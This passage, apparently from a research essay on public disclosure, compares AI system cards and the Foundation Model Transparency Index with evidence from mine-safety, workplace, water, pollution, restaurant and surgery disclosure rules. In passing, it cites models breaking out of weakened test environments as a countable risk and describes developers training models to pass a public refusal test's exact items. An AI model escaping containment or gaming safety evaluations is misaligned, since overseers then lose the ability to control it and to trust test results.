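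Willmott (2020) argues in *From self-government to government of the self* that Canada's First Nations Financial Transparency Act of 2013 had a comparable effect. The law requires First Nations governments, which represent Indigenous communities, to post their audited accounts and their chiefs' and councillors' salaries online. Willmott argues that this directed criticism away from the Canadian government and towards the First Nations' own leaders. The officials behind the policy hoped that Indigenous residents would use the figures to check, as taxpayers do, whether they were getting value for money. This is governmentality in a fairly pure form, since the state would be changing how residents dealt with their leaders without giving orders to either. But the officials' hopes are not evidence that residents came to think that way, and Indigenous leaders and scholars opposed the law politically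 and in court.

The legal scholar Larry Catá Backer extended the argument to companies in *Global Panopticism* (2008). States require companies to monitor and report on themselves, and large companies impose monitoring on their suppliers abroad. Backer argues that such monitoring enforces existing rules but also, in effect, lets whoever decides what to watch and report make new ones. That may be a private company with no public mandate.

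In most of these cases, most clearly those of the indicators and the Canadian law, the party that sets the terms is stronger than the party that has to account for itself. Leading AI developers are in a much stronger position than a First Nation or an indebted state. They have more money and technical knowledge than most readers of their system cards, so they have more room to influence the terms.

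### When the display is all there is

Decoupling means publicly maintaining a formal policy that does not affect how the work is done. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan set out the idea in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). They argued that organisations adopt many of their departments, procedures and plans because society expects them to. A hospital or school that lacks these loses legitimacy, and perhaps funding, whether or not they would improve its work.

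These expectations often conflict with the work. A procedure that looks rational to outsiders may be too rigid for the people who have to follow it, and two sets of outsiders may want incompatible things. The organisation copes by separating its formal structure from what its staff actually do. Managers then have good reason to avoid close inspection, which might reveal the gap. They measure what is easy to display, such as how many patients a hospital has treated, rather than whether the patients recovered. Nobody has to lie for this to happen, and Meyer and Rowan thought that people inside and outside such organisations mostly act in good faith, each assuming that the others are doing their jobs.

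Inspection may not close the gap, because it can become ceremonial too. The accounting scholar Michael Power made this case in *The Audit Society* (1997), after Britain had extended audit from company accounts to hospitals, schools and much else. Auditors often can't judge the work directly, so they check whether the organisation has a system for controlling it. Everybody is then reassured by complete records, although no one has established that the work is any good. Power thought audit could fail in two opposite ways. The organisation might decouple, giving the audit to a few specialists who keep it away from everyone else. Or the audit might "colonise" the organisation, so that people began to value only what auditors could check, which resembles what happened at the law schools.

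The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote about British universities while auditors were grading both their research and their teaching. In *The Tyranny of Transparency*, Strathern (2000) writes that "everyone knows" such exercises test how auditable academics' activities are. She argues that visibility can conceal things such as the trust between colleagues, the experience a department has built up, and research whose value may take generations to appear. No indicator captures these, so a reader who treats the indicators as a full account of the university will miss them.

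One of her examples, taken from the organisation theorist Haridimos Tsoukas, concerns local councils. In 1993 new regulations required British councils to publish 152 performance indicators. The indicator for helping elderly people with meals was the number of home helps. Some elderly people would have preferred a freezer and a microwave, but a council could improve its result on this indicator only by providing more home helps.

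A council that hires more home helps has changed what it does, so this is not decoupling. Strathern sees similar effects in universities, where scholars chasing high indicators had produced many new journals and publishers' lists of underprepared books. She also reports Power's observation that mistrust sustains auditing. Once managers stop trusting the people who do the work, they have to trust the inspectors, and soon someone audits the inspectors too.

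Sauder and Espeland accept that decoupling happens but dispute the usual explanation of when it fails. Earlier writers looked mainly at how strictly outsiders enforce their demands and how well an organisation can hide its activities. By those criteria, the law schools should have been able to protect themselves at least partly, because *U.S. News* could not punish anyone and saw only the data it collected. Sauder and Espeland add that decoupling also depends on whether people inside the organisation adopt the outside standard as their own. An organisation cannot keep a measure from affecting its work if the people meant to prevent this already think in terms of that measure.

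The American Bar Association, which accredits law schools, could withdraw its approval from a school, a far heavier penalty than a drop in a magazine's ranking. But its full inspections came years apart and most schools could expect to pass, so a dean could prepare for the visit and then think about other things. The ranking came out every year, placed each school above or below its rivals, and was easy for any applicant to understand. Regular, public comparison seems to have mattered more here than the power to punish.

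### Resistance from below

Foucault holds in *The Subject and Power* that power relations could not exist without "points of insubordination", or possible means of escape. The law schools' resistance mostly tied them more closely to the rankings, because an administrator who games a ranking accepts a high rank as the goal. People can also resist by making something else visible.

Weiskopf (2023), in *Dis/organising visibilities*, calls this counter-transparency. His example is Edward Snowden, the contractor who in 2013 gave journalists secret documents on surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Snowden exposed the people who were watching, and he chose what the public would see. Weiskopf connects this with Foucault's phrase about refusing to be governed "like that and at that cost". On this view, people fight over transparency, and those at the top of an organisation do not always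 control it.

An AI company's staff could reveal a gap between its system card and its conduct. If an engineer gave a newspaper the messages in which managers agreed to cut a test short, readers would have information that the company had not selected for them. Managers who thought such a leak likely would have a reason to keep their conduct in line with the system card, as long as staff knew enough to recognise a gap. They might also put less in writing.

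### What each account predicts for AI developers

None of the authors above studied AI developers, so the predictions that follow are inferences from their accounts.

If publication disciplines a developer, the effects should appear well before release day. Staff would run the system card's tests during training because they would be anxious about the results. They would argue over a bad result even if no outsider was likely to notice it, and executives' careers would suffer when the figures compared badly with a rival's. If the developer has decoupled its disclosures from its work, a documentation team would gather the results after management had set the release date, and the card could grow longer every year without anyone who had authority over the release needing to read it.

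The two accounts also lead to different predictions about risks that the documents hardly cover. Law schools moved money from unmeasured purposes to measured ones. A disciplined developer might likewise move engineers from protecting the model's files against theft, which outsiders can't observe, to working on the refusal tests that readers compare. Under decoupling, publishing would not affect either effort. If a developer improved both about equally, neither account would explain it very well, and a general fear of accidents would be a more likely cause.

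Gaming is evidence against complete decoupling. Suppose a developer trains its model to refuse the exact requests in a well-known public test, but the model still answers the same requests when they are worded slightly differently. The company has spent money and changed the model to look better, so the measure has affected the company's conduct, though not the model's safety. When law schools gamed the magazine's ranking, the magazine could change its formula. A critic of a system card usually can't change the test, and the developer that chose it can replace it if it becomes inconvenient.

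The decoupling account also doesn't easily explain why a developer would rewrite a commitment that has become hard to keep. If nobody inside took the document seriously, the company could leave the promise on its website and ignore it. Revising the text first suggests that staff, lawyers or reporters would have noticed the breach. If so, the written promise constrains the company somewhat, though not enough to make it do what it originally said.

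The evidence from law schools suggests that current system cards are weak at disciplining developers. They do not give each developer a single score on a common scale, and even one company's grade can cover very different test results, as Anthropic's "low" for misalignment risk does. A manager at a rival company would struggle to tell from such a grade whether his own model was ahead or behind. Outside groups do rank developers on how much they disclose, but these rankings put direct pressure on companies' reporting and only indirect pressure on their conduct.

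The biggest difference from Foucault's examples is that developers largely write the standards they are judged against. The owner of the 1809 workshop wrote the rules for his workers, and *U.S. News* wrote the formula for the law schools. A frontier developer usually chooses its own risk thresholds, many of the tests and the wording of the result. Strathern describes a closer case in British teaching audits, which checked university departments against the departments' own aims. She compares the audits with ceremonial gift-giving in Mount Hagen, Papua New Guinea, where a clan displays the wealth it is about to give and the audience judges it against the clan's earlier promises. Those occasions are tense, so people can feel pressure from a standard they set themselves. But the recipients in Mount Hagen can check whether the clan kept its promises, because they remember them and can count the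 gifts.

SB 53 fits governmentality better than discipline in this respect, because it requires large frontier developers to follow their own safety frameworks but lets them decide much of the content. A company could take that duty seriously and still not be very safe. Suppose it decides that a model is too dangerous to release if it completes more than 20% of a set of simulated attacks. Its engineers work hard to bring a model down from 26% to 19%, and the company then releases it. Publication has changed the company's conduct, and nobody has gamed the test. Whether the public is any safer depends on whether the company chose the right threshold.

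## What has public disclosure done to firms in other industries?

Economists have studied disclosure rules for mines, workplaces, water suppliers, gas wells, factories, restaurants and hospitals. These rules often applied to some firms but not to similar ones, a contrast that is hard to find among AI developers. Researchers can then estimate a rule's effect by comparing how the two groups changed. In four of the seven cases below, firms probably became safer. The evidence on two others is disputed, and in the last case disclosure seems to have harmed the sickest patients.

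### Where firms became safer

In April 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded by adding a section on mine safety to the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mainly about financial services. Mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, now had to list their mines' serious safety citations, proposed penalties and deaths in their quarterly and annual financial reports. If an inspector issued an "imminent danger order", the company usually had to announce it within four business days.

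All of this information was already public, because the mine-safety regulator had been posting its inspection results online since 2000, typically within a day. In *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*, Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2016) could therefore isolate the effect of putting known facts where more people would see them. They compared mines owned by SEC-registered companies with other American mines between 2002 and 2013. The comparison of citations covered 2,726 mines in the first group and 23,533 in the second.

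Relative to the other mines, the first group's citations per inspection hour fell by about 11% and its injuries per hour worked by about 13%. Coal output per hour worked fell by 7.1%, which the researchers estimate raised labour costs by about 0.9% of revenue, so the companies seem to have paid for the extra safety. The version Christensen and colleagues published in a journal in 2017 has the same conclusions.

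The main weakness is that the explosion itself may have affected the two groups differently, since large public companies may have had more to fear from public anger. Mines do react to disasters. *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, estimates that accident rates at mines in the same state fall by 18% to 80% in the second year after a disaster. Christensen and colleagues therefore looked at a 2006 law that followed a similar disaster but applied to every mine. The two groups responded to that law in much the same way, so public anger is a less likely explanation for the gap that opened after 2010.

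Minor citations, which companies did not have to disclose, fell as well. This is some evidence against the possibility that inspectors became more lenient once they knew that investors would see serious citations. If inspectors had been downgrading serious violations, they would have issued more minor citations. The injury figures are also fairly hard to manipulate, because they count only deaths, permanent disabilities and injuries that kept a miner off work for at least a week.

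Investors seem to have contributed to the change. Before the law, an imminent danger order that appeared only on the regulator's website had no detectable effect on the owner's share price. After the law, the share price fell by an average of 0.7% relative to the market over five days, although the statistical evidence is fairly weak. Mutual funds also reduced their holdings, especially funds that advertised socially responsible investment. Investors could have looked up the same orders for free, but few people visited the website, and it was often hard to tell which parent company owned a mine.

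The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) tried a more aggressive kind of publicity. In 2009 it began issuing press releases about workplaces with safety penalties above an unannounced cutoff, which was $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in the rest. Where the cutoff was $40,000, a factory with a $41,000 penalty is probably much like one with a $39,000 penalty, except that local newspapers are more likely to learn about its violations.

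Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, compared workplaces near a firm just above the cutoff for a press release with workplaces near a firm just below it. A press release led to 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres, although OSHA had not publicised anything about them. They also had fewer injuries. Johnson estimates that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to achieve the same effect as one press release. His 2017 draft reported the same 73% fall in violations but put the number of inspections at 40 or more, so the inspection estimate is less certain than the fall itself.

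OSHA records violations only where it inspects, and it inspects fewer than 1% of workplaces in a year. If a press release changes which workplaces OSHA inspects, the fall in violations may partly reflect a different set of workplaces. For example, workers at a fairly safe plant might read about a neighbour's fine and complain about a small hazard. An inspector would then visit and find little wrong, which would lower the local average number of violations without any plant becoming safer. Johnson's appendix sets out this problem formally.

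*Regulation by shaming* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the study, reports that only workplaces in areas with strong unions improved after a press release. If press releases worked by making managers expect an OSHA inspection, workplaces elsewhere should have improved too. Johnson argues that workers in the strong-union areas could use the bad publicity to demand safer conditions. In slides from 2022, he adds that the effect was larger where local newspapers were strong.

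Disclosure puts less obvious pressure on water suppliers, because a household can rarely change its supplier. In 1996 Congress required community suppliers to give customers a yearly report on contaminants and violations of the drinking-water rules. *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (Bennear and Olmstead, 2008) followed 517 suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. Larger suppliers, which had to mail the report directly to customers, reduced their total violations by 30% to 44%. Severe health violations fell by 40% to 57%, according to the Transparency Policy Project, a research group that reviews disclosure laws.

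Massachusetts is only one state, and its large suppliers may have improved during those years for other reasons that didn't apply to small ones. Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2023), in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, extended the research to the whole country. They found no evidence that suppliers had reduced their conspicuous violations by neglecting other standards. The response also didn't depend on customers' demographic or political characteristics. If customer complaints were driving the improvement, one might expect suppliers with more vocal customers to improve more, so the results fit embarrassment among managers at least as well.

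Hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, releases oil and gas by pumping fluid into rock at high pressure. From about 2010, many US states required operators to disclose details of their drilling and the chemicals in their fluids. Bonetti, Leuz and Michelon (2025), in *Internalizing Externalities through Public Pressure*, measured the effect using the concentration in surface water of salts that fracking typically leaves behind, rather than anything the operators reported. Concentrations fell by 9% to 14% after the rules took effect. The range in a 2023 version of the paper was 9% to 17%.

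Drilling did not decline significantly, so companies leaving cannot alone explain the cleaner water. Leuz and colleagues report that operators polluted less per unit of production, and the 2023 version of their paper also reports fewer wastewater spills. The improvements were largest where local media and activism were strong, which supports their view that public pressure was responsible. This pattern also points to the study's main weakness, which is that states chose whether and when to require disclosure. A state where voters were already worried about fracking may have pressured operators in other ways at the same time.

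### Where the evidence is disputed

Advocates of disclosure have cited the Toxics Release Inventory for longer than any other case. Since 1987, American factories have had to report how much of each listed chemical they release into air, water and land. The Mackinac Center, a think tank, cites government figures showing that reported releases of the originally listed chemicals fell by 42%, or nearly 1.5 billion pounds, from their 1988 level. Nobody had tracked these releases nationally before the inventory began, so researchers cannot tell whether they were already falling.

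Factories mostly estimate their own releases, and lowering an estimate costs much less than installing a new filter. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared factories' reports with readings from government air monitors and found that large reported drops did not always match similar drops at the monitors. Errors can also make pollution look worse than it is. ProPublica reporters investigated an apparent dangerous hot spot in the data for Portland and found that it did not exist.

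Even where releases actually fell, other regulations may have been responsible. Bui, in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, studied petroleum refineries and concluded that earlier accounts had overstated the inventory's effect and understated that of conventional regulation. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was also setting direct limits on toxic air pollution. Fraas and Egorenkov (2018), in *Retrospective Analyses Are Hard*, examined five such rules from 1995 to 2000 and estimated that they led to important reductions in two industries, printing and publishing and pulp and paper. A study that attributed the whole fall in releases to disclosure would count some of these reductions as effects of disclosure.

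The inventory's usual headline figure is also a poor measure of harm because it counts pounds regardless of toxicity. Suppose a plant releases 1,000 pounds of a mild irritant and 10 pounds of a carcinogen that is 500 times as harmful per pound. Halving the irritant releases would cut the plant's total by about half but the harm by only about 8%. Halving the carcinogen releases instead would cut the harm by about 42% but hardly change the total.

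*Information Disclosure Policy*, another working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, finds this pattern across American states. In states that only spread the data more widely, plants released fewer pounds of chemicals but the risk to health hardly changed. Health risks fell significantly in states that processed the data. The inventory may therefore have failed partly because its raw figures were not turned into something people could use.

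Los Angeles restaurant grades are much easier to use, but their effect on illness is just as uncertain. In 2003 the economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie compared Los Angeles with the rest of California from 1995 to 1999. They concluded that the grades, which restaurants began posting in 1998, had reduced hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20%. This became one of the best-known findings in research on disclosure.

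Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, repeated the analysis with more hospital data and with records of illnesses that doctors must report, and found that the earlier result did not hold. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state in the years before the grades appeared. In a separate summary, Ho and colleagues explain that illness then fell sharply across southern California in 1998, including in counties that had not changed how they graded restaurants.

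With a pattern like this, the apparent effect of the grades depends on which counties Los Angeles is compared with. Suppose that after the grades are introduced, admissions fall from 100 to 70 in Los Angeles, from 100 to 90 in northern counties, and from 100 to 70 in neighbouring southern counties. The fall in Los Angeles is 20 admissions larger than in the north, which looks like an effect of the grades, but no larger than in the neighbouring counties.

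In their reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintain that admissions fell in Los Angeles relative to the rest of California, but acknowledge that the fall is statistically insignificant when compared with the rest of the south, though pronounced when compared with the centre and north. The grades could still have worked if restaurants in neighbouring counties had also cleaned up, perhaps because they belonged to the same chains. But the end of a regional outbreak would also explain a fall across the whole region, and that explanation requires fewer assumptions.

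This does not prove that the grades failed. Ho and colleagues found that a few outbreaks account for the vast majority of admissions, so chance can easily look like an effect in a short study. When they used methods that guard against this, they could not have detected even a substantial effect in the data. Other evidence suggests that diners do use hygiene information when they see it. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study of San Francisco restaurants on the review site Yelp, found that posting scores reduced customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to the others. A special alert for the worst restaurants reduced those intentions by a further 9% and made a restaurant less likely to receive a second alert.

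Public grades can also change how inspectors score restaurants. Christensen and colleagues note that Jin and Leslie's original study found inspectors more likely to give scores just above a grade's threshold once customers would see the grade. The Transparency Policy Project reports that Ho's earlier research found grade inflation in San Diego and large inconsistencies among inspectors in New York. A higher grade in these cities may mean that a restaurant is cleaner, or only that its inspector scored it leniently.

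### When surgeons choose their patients

The most troubling case is the report cards that New York and Pennsylvania published on how patients fared after coronary artery bypass surgery, which restores blood flow to the heart. They seem almost ideal, because patients could look for a better hospital and surgeons with poor results would have a reason to improve.

In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) compared heart patients in the two states with similar patients elsewhere, before and after the report cards appeared. They used national records from Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers older Americans. The cards helped match patients with suitable hospitals, but they also led surgeons and hospitals to select their patients. According to a University of Bristol summary, hospitals performed fewer bypass operations on severely ill patients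 and gave them less effective treatments that the cards did not cover. Dranove and colleagues concluded that, on balance, care used more resources and health outcomes got worse, particularly for sicker patients.

Suppose a surgeon operates on 90 ordinary patients, of whom 2% die, and 10 severely ill patients, of whom 20% die. His overall death rate is 3.8%. If he turns the severely ill patients away, his rate falls to 2%, although he is no better at surgery. If 30% of those patients die without the operation, three of the ten die instead of two, and none of the ten appears on his report card.

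Adjusting the figures for how ill the patients are reduces the temptation to do this but cannot remove it, because a surgeon who examines a patient may see signs of danger that no record contains. The researchers limited their conclusion to "at least in the short run", and their data cover mainly older patients in two states. Over a longer period, some surgeons might have improved enough to outweigh the harm. Still, the patients who were harmed most were the ones who probably most needed good surgery.

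### What separates the successes from the failures

The successful cases tend to share five conditions. The measure was close to the harm, readers could compare firms, and some of those readers could do something that mattered to the firm. Someone other than the firm checked the facts, and improving cost the firm less than being exposed. The table applies these conditions to the seven cases. Its entries are judgements drawn from the studies, which did not use this list.

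| Case and result | Close to the harm? | Comparable? | Readers able to act? | Independent checking? | Improving cheaper than exposure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine-safety reports: fewer citations and injuries | Fairly: serious violations and deaths | Yes: the same items for every registered owner | Yes: investors can sell | Yes: government inspectors | Probably |
| Workplace press releases: fewer violations and injuries nearby | Fairly: violations | Partly: only large penalties appear | Yes, where unions are strong | Yes: government inspectors | Apparently, where unions are strong |
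| Drinking-water reports: fewer violations | Yes: contaminants and violations | Yes: against legal limits | Weakly: few can switch supplier | Partly: official limits, but the supplier writes the report | Unknown |
| Fracking disclosure: less salt in surface water | Partly: chemicals used, not pollution caused | Partly | Yes, where media and activists are strong | Partly: outsiders can test the water | Probably: drilling did not fall much |
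| Toxics Release Inventory: lower reported releases, true effect disputed | Poorly: pounds, not risk to health | Partly: the list of chemicals changed | Weakly, unless someone processes the data | Weak: factories' own estimates | Unclear: a lower estimate is cheaper still |
| Restaurant grades: effect on illness disputed | Partly: hygiene, not illness | Yes in form, but inspectors vary | Yes: diners can go elsewhere | Yes, but inspectors may be lenient | Unclear |
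| Surgery report cards: worse outcomes for sicker patients | Yes: patients' outcomes | Partly: patients differ | Yes: patients can choose | Partly: doctors control who enters the figures | Perhaps, but avoiding sick patients was cheaper still |

The surgery report cards do well on most of these conditions, so the fifth needs to be stricter. Improving has to be easier than being exposed, and also easier than any way of avoiding exposure without improving. Surgeons could refuse patients, factories could revise their estimates, and law schools moved weaker students into part-time programmes. Mine owners had fewer easy options, because government inspectors had to visit every underground mine four or more times a year and every surface mine two or more times. Owners could still close or sell a dangerous mine. Christensen and colleagues found somewhat more closures of the most dangerous mines,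 which at least removed the danger, but no increase in their sale to private firms.

Independent checking seems to matter most where firms produce the figures themselves. The inventory and the mine reports both relied on companies to publish bad news about themselves, but mine owners were repeating what inspectors had already recorded, so anyone could find an omitted citation in the public database. A factory that understated its emissions could be caught only if there was a monitor nearby and someone compared its readings with the factory's reported figures.

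It is harder to judge how much readers' ability to act matters. It explains the workplace results well, since press releases seem to have had no effect where workers had little bargaining power. But drinking water suppliers improved even though customers could not switch to another supplier and, according to the Transparency Policy Project, the reports had improved little in quality or use. Perhaps a few complaints to local officials are enough, or perhaps managers dislike mailing bad news to their neighbours. Either way, readers may be able to influence a firm even when they cannot stop buying from it.

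Seven cases are too few to show which conditions are necessary, particularly because several of the conditions tend to occur together. For example, a government that sends inspectors also tends to record their findings in a standard form, which makes firms comparable. The cases are also not a random sample. Economists study disclosure where they can count violations, injuries or deaths, so the published evidence is mostly about frequent harms.

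### When the harm is too rare to count

Changes in injury rates were hard to measure even in mines, because in at least half of the yearly observations that Christensen and colleagues used, a mine had no injury serious enough to include. They could detect a 13% fall because they had records from thousands of mines over twelve years. Foodborne illness in California was more common, but a few outbreaks caused most of the hospital admissions, which made the effect of restaurant grades almost impossible to estimate.

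If the harm were much rarer, researchers would have almost no cases to count. Suppose each of twenty companies has an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster every year, and a disclosure rule cuts this to 0.5%. The chance of ten years without a disaster would rise from about 13% to about 37%. Ten such years would therefore be only weak evidence that the rule had worked, even though it had halved the risk. A single disaster would also be weak evidence that the rule had failed, since at least one would be likely in either case.

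The first condition, a measure close to the harm, is therefore the hardest to apply to a harm that has never happened. The obvious substitute is to disclose something that comes before the harm, as the mine reports do with safety violations. But it was debatable whether fewer violations meant fewer injuries, so Christensen and colleagues had to test the injury records separately. No such records exist for an unprecedented harm. An AI developer can count how often its model breaks out of a deliberately weakened test environment, but it cannot yet show how many break-outs correspond to one catastrophe, or that halving the number of break-outs would reduce the risk of catastrophe.

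Readers can compare the results that developers publish from the same test, but not the conclusions developers draw from them. If two developers both describe the chance of a catastrophe as "low", nobody can tell which one is better at estimating it, because there is no history of catastrophes to judge by. An unusually careful developer might even report a higher risk because it had looked harder.

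Independent checking would carry over to AI only in part. An inspector could confirm that a developer ran a test, recorded the result honestly and installed the safeguard it described. This would improve on the Toxics Release Inventory, where factories report their own estimates. But the inspector could not confirm that the safeguard was strong enough to stop an attack that nobody has attempted. A mine inspector who cites a missing roof support, by contrast, can rely on a long record of roof collapses.

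Readers' ability to act depends less on how often the harm occurs. A large customer can cancel a contract over a worrying test result, and skilled staff can leave. But when the harm is rare, few people at any time have a direct reason to act. Miners, factory workers and households near a gas well had such a reason, because they could expect to suffer if the firm did nothing, and some were already suffering.

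The last condition is also harder to meet, because the company pays for safety now and may never face the harm. A mine owner can roughly compare the cost of a new roof support with the likely cost of fines, injuries and a lower share price. A manager has no past losses to use in estimating the cost of an unprecedented disaster, so that cost may look like zero until the disaster happens. In mining, this problem has often been corrected only after a disaster. The 1977 law that created the mine-safety regulator's current agency, the 2006 law and the Dodd-Frank section each followed miners' deaths, and the companies that survived could learn from them. Learning from disasters is far less acceptable if the first one could be much larger than a mine explosion.

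## How much do AI developers disclose, and do public rankings move them?

In other industries, disclosure tended to work better when readers could compare firms, which is difficult with system cards. Since 2023, outside groups have tried to make comparison easier by scoring AI developers against common criteria. The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much each company discloses about its leading foundation model, a large general-purpose model that other products build on. The AI Safety Index also grades companies' safety practices. If public comparison disciplines AI developers as it did law schools, their disclosures should change first, because the rankings mostly measure disclosure.

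### How the Transparency Index works

Researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton launched the Foundation Model Transparency Index in October 2023. In Stanford HAI's announcement, *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Rishi Bommasani, one of the index's leaders, said he hoped that comparison with competitors would motivate companies to be more open.

The latest version of the index (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025) scores a company on 100 yes-or-no questions about its leading model, with one point for each adequate disclosure. Of these, 34 cover what went into the model, such as training data and computing power, 30 cover the model itself, including its risks, and 36 cover what happens once people use it. Companies earn points for disclosing, whatever they disclose, so one that publishes its carbon emissions from training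 gets the same point whether the figure is large or small. For some questions, a company can earn the point by saying that it lacks the information and naming the firm that has it.

In April 2025 the team asked 23 companies to write a report addressing every question. Seven agreed and had four weeks to write it, or up to six weeks with an extension. The team compiled reports for six companies that had not agreed, including Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek, using public sources and help from an AI agent. Two researchers then scored each answer independently. They disagreed on 138 of the 1,300 answers and settled those by discussion.

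Each company then saw its draft score and had a week to make a first reply. It could correct mistakes or disclose new information. On average, companies clarified, corrected or added to their answers on 18.9 indicators, and their scores rose by 9.7 points. Nearly a quarter of the final average score therefore came from changes made after companies saw their draft scores.

### Why the average fell

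The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in the latest edition, published in December 2025. The table gives the scores of ten companies.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | not scored | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | not scored | 56 | 72 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
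| Mistral | not scored | 55 | 18 |
| xAI | not scored | not scored | 14 |
| Midjourney | not scored | not scored | 14 |
| Average of all companies scored that year | 37 | 58 | 41 |

Most of the 17-point fall after 2024 comes from a change in the companies the index covered. The 2025 edition added Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Midjourney, which averaged 21.5, and left out five companies from the year before. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell five or six points, from about 55 in 2024 to 49 in 2025. Seven of the nine scored lower, but large rises at IBM and Writer offset much of the loss.

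Those nine companies also faced harder questions. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, while 55 were new and the team rewrote, split or merged the rest. Under the old rules, a company could earn a point for listing its model's capabilities in vague terms such as "text generation". It now has to list the capabilities it deliberately improved in the later stages of training.

The team has also changed how it gathers answers. In 2023 it searched for public information itself, in 2024 it relied on companies' own reports, and in 2025 it used both methods. Companies that wrote their own reports in 2025 scored about twice as high as the others, partly because they could disclose facts that no researcher would have found. Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025, which may explain some of their decline, although Anthropic discussed its draft score with the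 team at length.

Comparing what one company disclosed on the same point in different years is more informative. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but did not name one in 2025. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, stopped disclosing the size of its training data. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 described how the company's reviewers and automated systems detected misuse, and when it would warn, suspend or ban a user. The card for o3, a later model, contained little on this subject beyond a statement that the model could refuse to generate certain images.

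Mistral's fall reflects a change in how it released its models as well as in how much it wrote about them. Its leading model in 2024 was open-weight, meaning that anyone could download it, while its leading model in 2025 was closed. Wan and colleagues offer these cases as examples, so the cases show that some companies became less open but not how much of the fall in the average is real.

### What the ranking brought into the open

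The index's second edition provides the clearest evidence that it can change disclosure. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) reports that 14 of the 19 companies contacted submitted reports, which contained previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Several companies revealed for the first time how much computing power they had used to train their models. According to Wan and colleagues, companies also set up internal processes to prepare their answers. Preparing these answers, like filling in a model card, may change a company even before anyone reads them.

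But the researchers had asked companies directly for the information, and the companies might have answered a similar questionnaire that did not rank them. The people who credit the index with the improvement also run it, although in 2024 they claimed only that it drives improvement together with other interventions. Some of the new information was also easy to give, such as several companies' clarification that they had not used human labour to create training data.

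Stanford CRFM, which produces the index, reports in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) that the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. One company said its team was too busy. Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia were among those that declined, and the index did not score them. Microsoft had taken part in 2024. Law schools that refused to cooperate with the magazine, by contrast, were still ranked.

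The index did produce some new disclosures in 2025, including about how companies protect their model weights, the files that contain a trained model, from theft. Sixteen companies had promised the Biden administration that they would do this, but an earlier study found that 11 of them had published nothing about how they were doing it by the end of 2024. Eight of the 13 companies in the 2025 index described their security measures, and Wan and colleagues say that the index led to some of these disclosures. However, a company could earn this point by describing precautions it had taken years before, so the gain in reporting does not show that any model became harder to steal.

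### Why the largest developers score in the middle

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. In 2025 they scored between 31 and 46, and together with DeepSeek they held fourth to ninth place. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little incentive to be highly transparent.

The evidence that companies try to avoid the bottom of the rankings is mixed. Amazon rose from 12, the lowest score in 2023, to 41 a year later, as one would expect if its rank had embarrassed it. But Meta fell from the top score in 2023 to one point below DeepSeek in 2025, even though it had written its own report and, like every other company, had a chance to add to it after seeing its draft score. Any concern Meta's managers had about their rank was not enough to prevent the fall.

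The five companies might also have landed in the middle without considering the ranking. They publish less than the other companies about how they build their models, but slightly more about how people may use them. Large companies have the staff to write detailed usage and privacy policies, which their lawyers would probably want even without a ranking. These policies earn a company enough points to stay off the bottom, but secrecy about data and computing power keeps it from the top.

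The evidence better supports the idea that some developers gain little from leading the rankings. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses, IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon, averaged 68. The seven that sell to both businesses and consumers averaged 30, and the two that focus on consumers averaged 22.5. A business that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of that model's risks, so it has a reason to ask how the developer made it. IBM advertises its models as offering "enterprise-grade trust". But Amazon scored only 39, so having business customers does not guarantee openness.

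IBM probably also had less to lose by disclosing. It put the total cost of the model it submitted at $10 million, and a competitor would have more to learn from how a frontier model was built. In general, the companies whose models are thought to have used the most computing power disclosed the least about it. Google explained that such figures could reveal trade secrets and help bad actors. For 27 of the 100 indicators, Anthropic replied that the information was proprietary. In the earlier example of ten developers, a downside to publishing was enough to keep half of them silent, and something similar may be happening here.

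This also affects which safety information companies publish. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, which help to sell the models. Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published evidence on how well their safeguards worked. Wan and colleagues point out that reporting risks could expose a company to lawsuits from customers its model harms.

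Of all the companies, IBM behaved most like a law school trying to raise its rank. In 2025 the index team supplied sample answers for the first time, and nearly all of IBM's answers followed their format. Its score rose by 31 points. IBM had evidently studied how the index awarded points, and the public learned a good deal as a result, including how the company divided its spending between data, experiments and training.

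### Grading practices as well as documents

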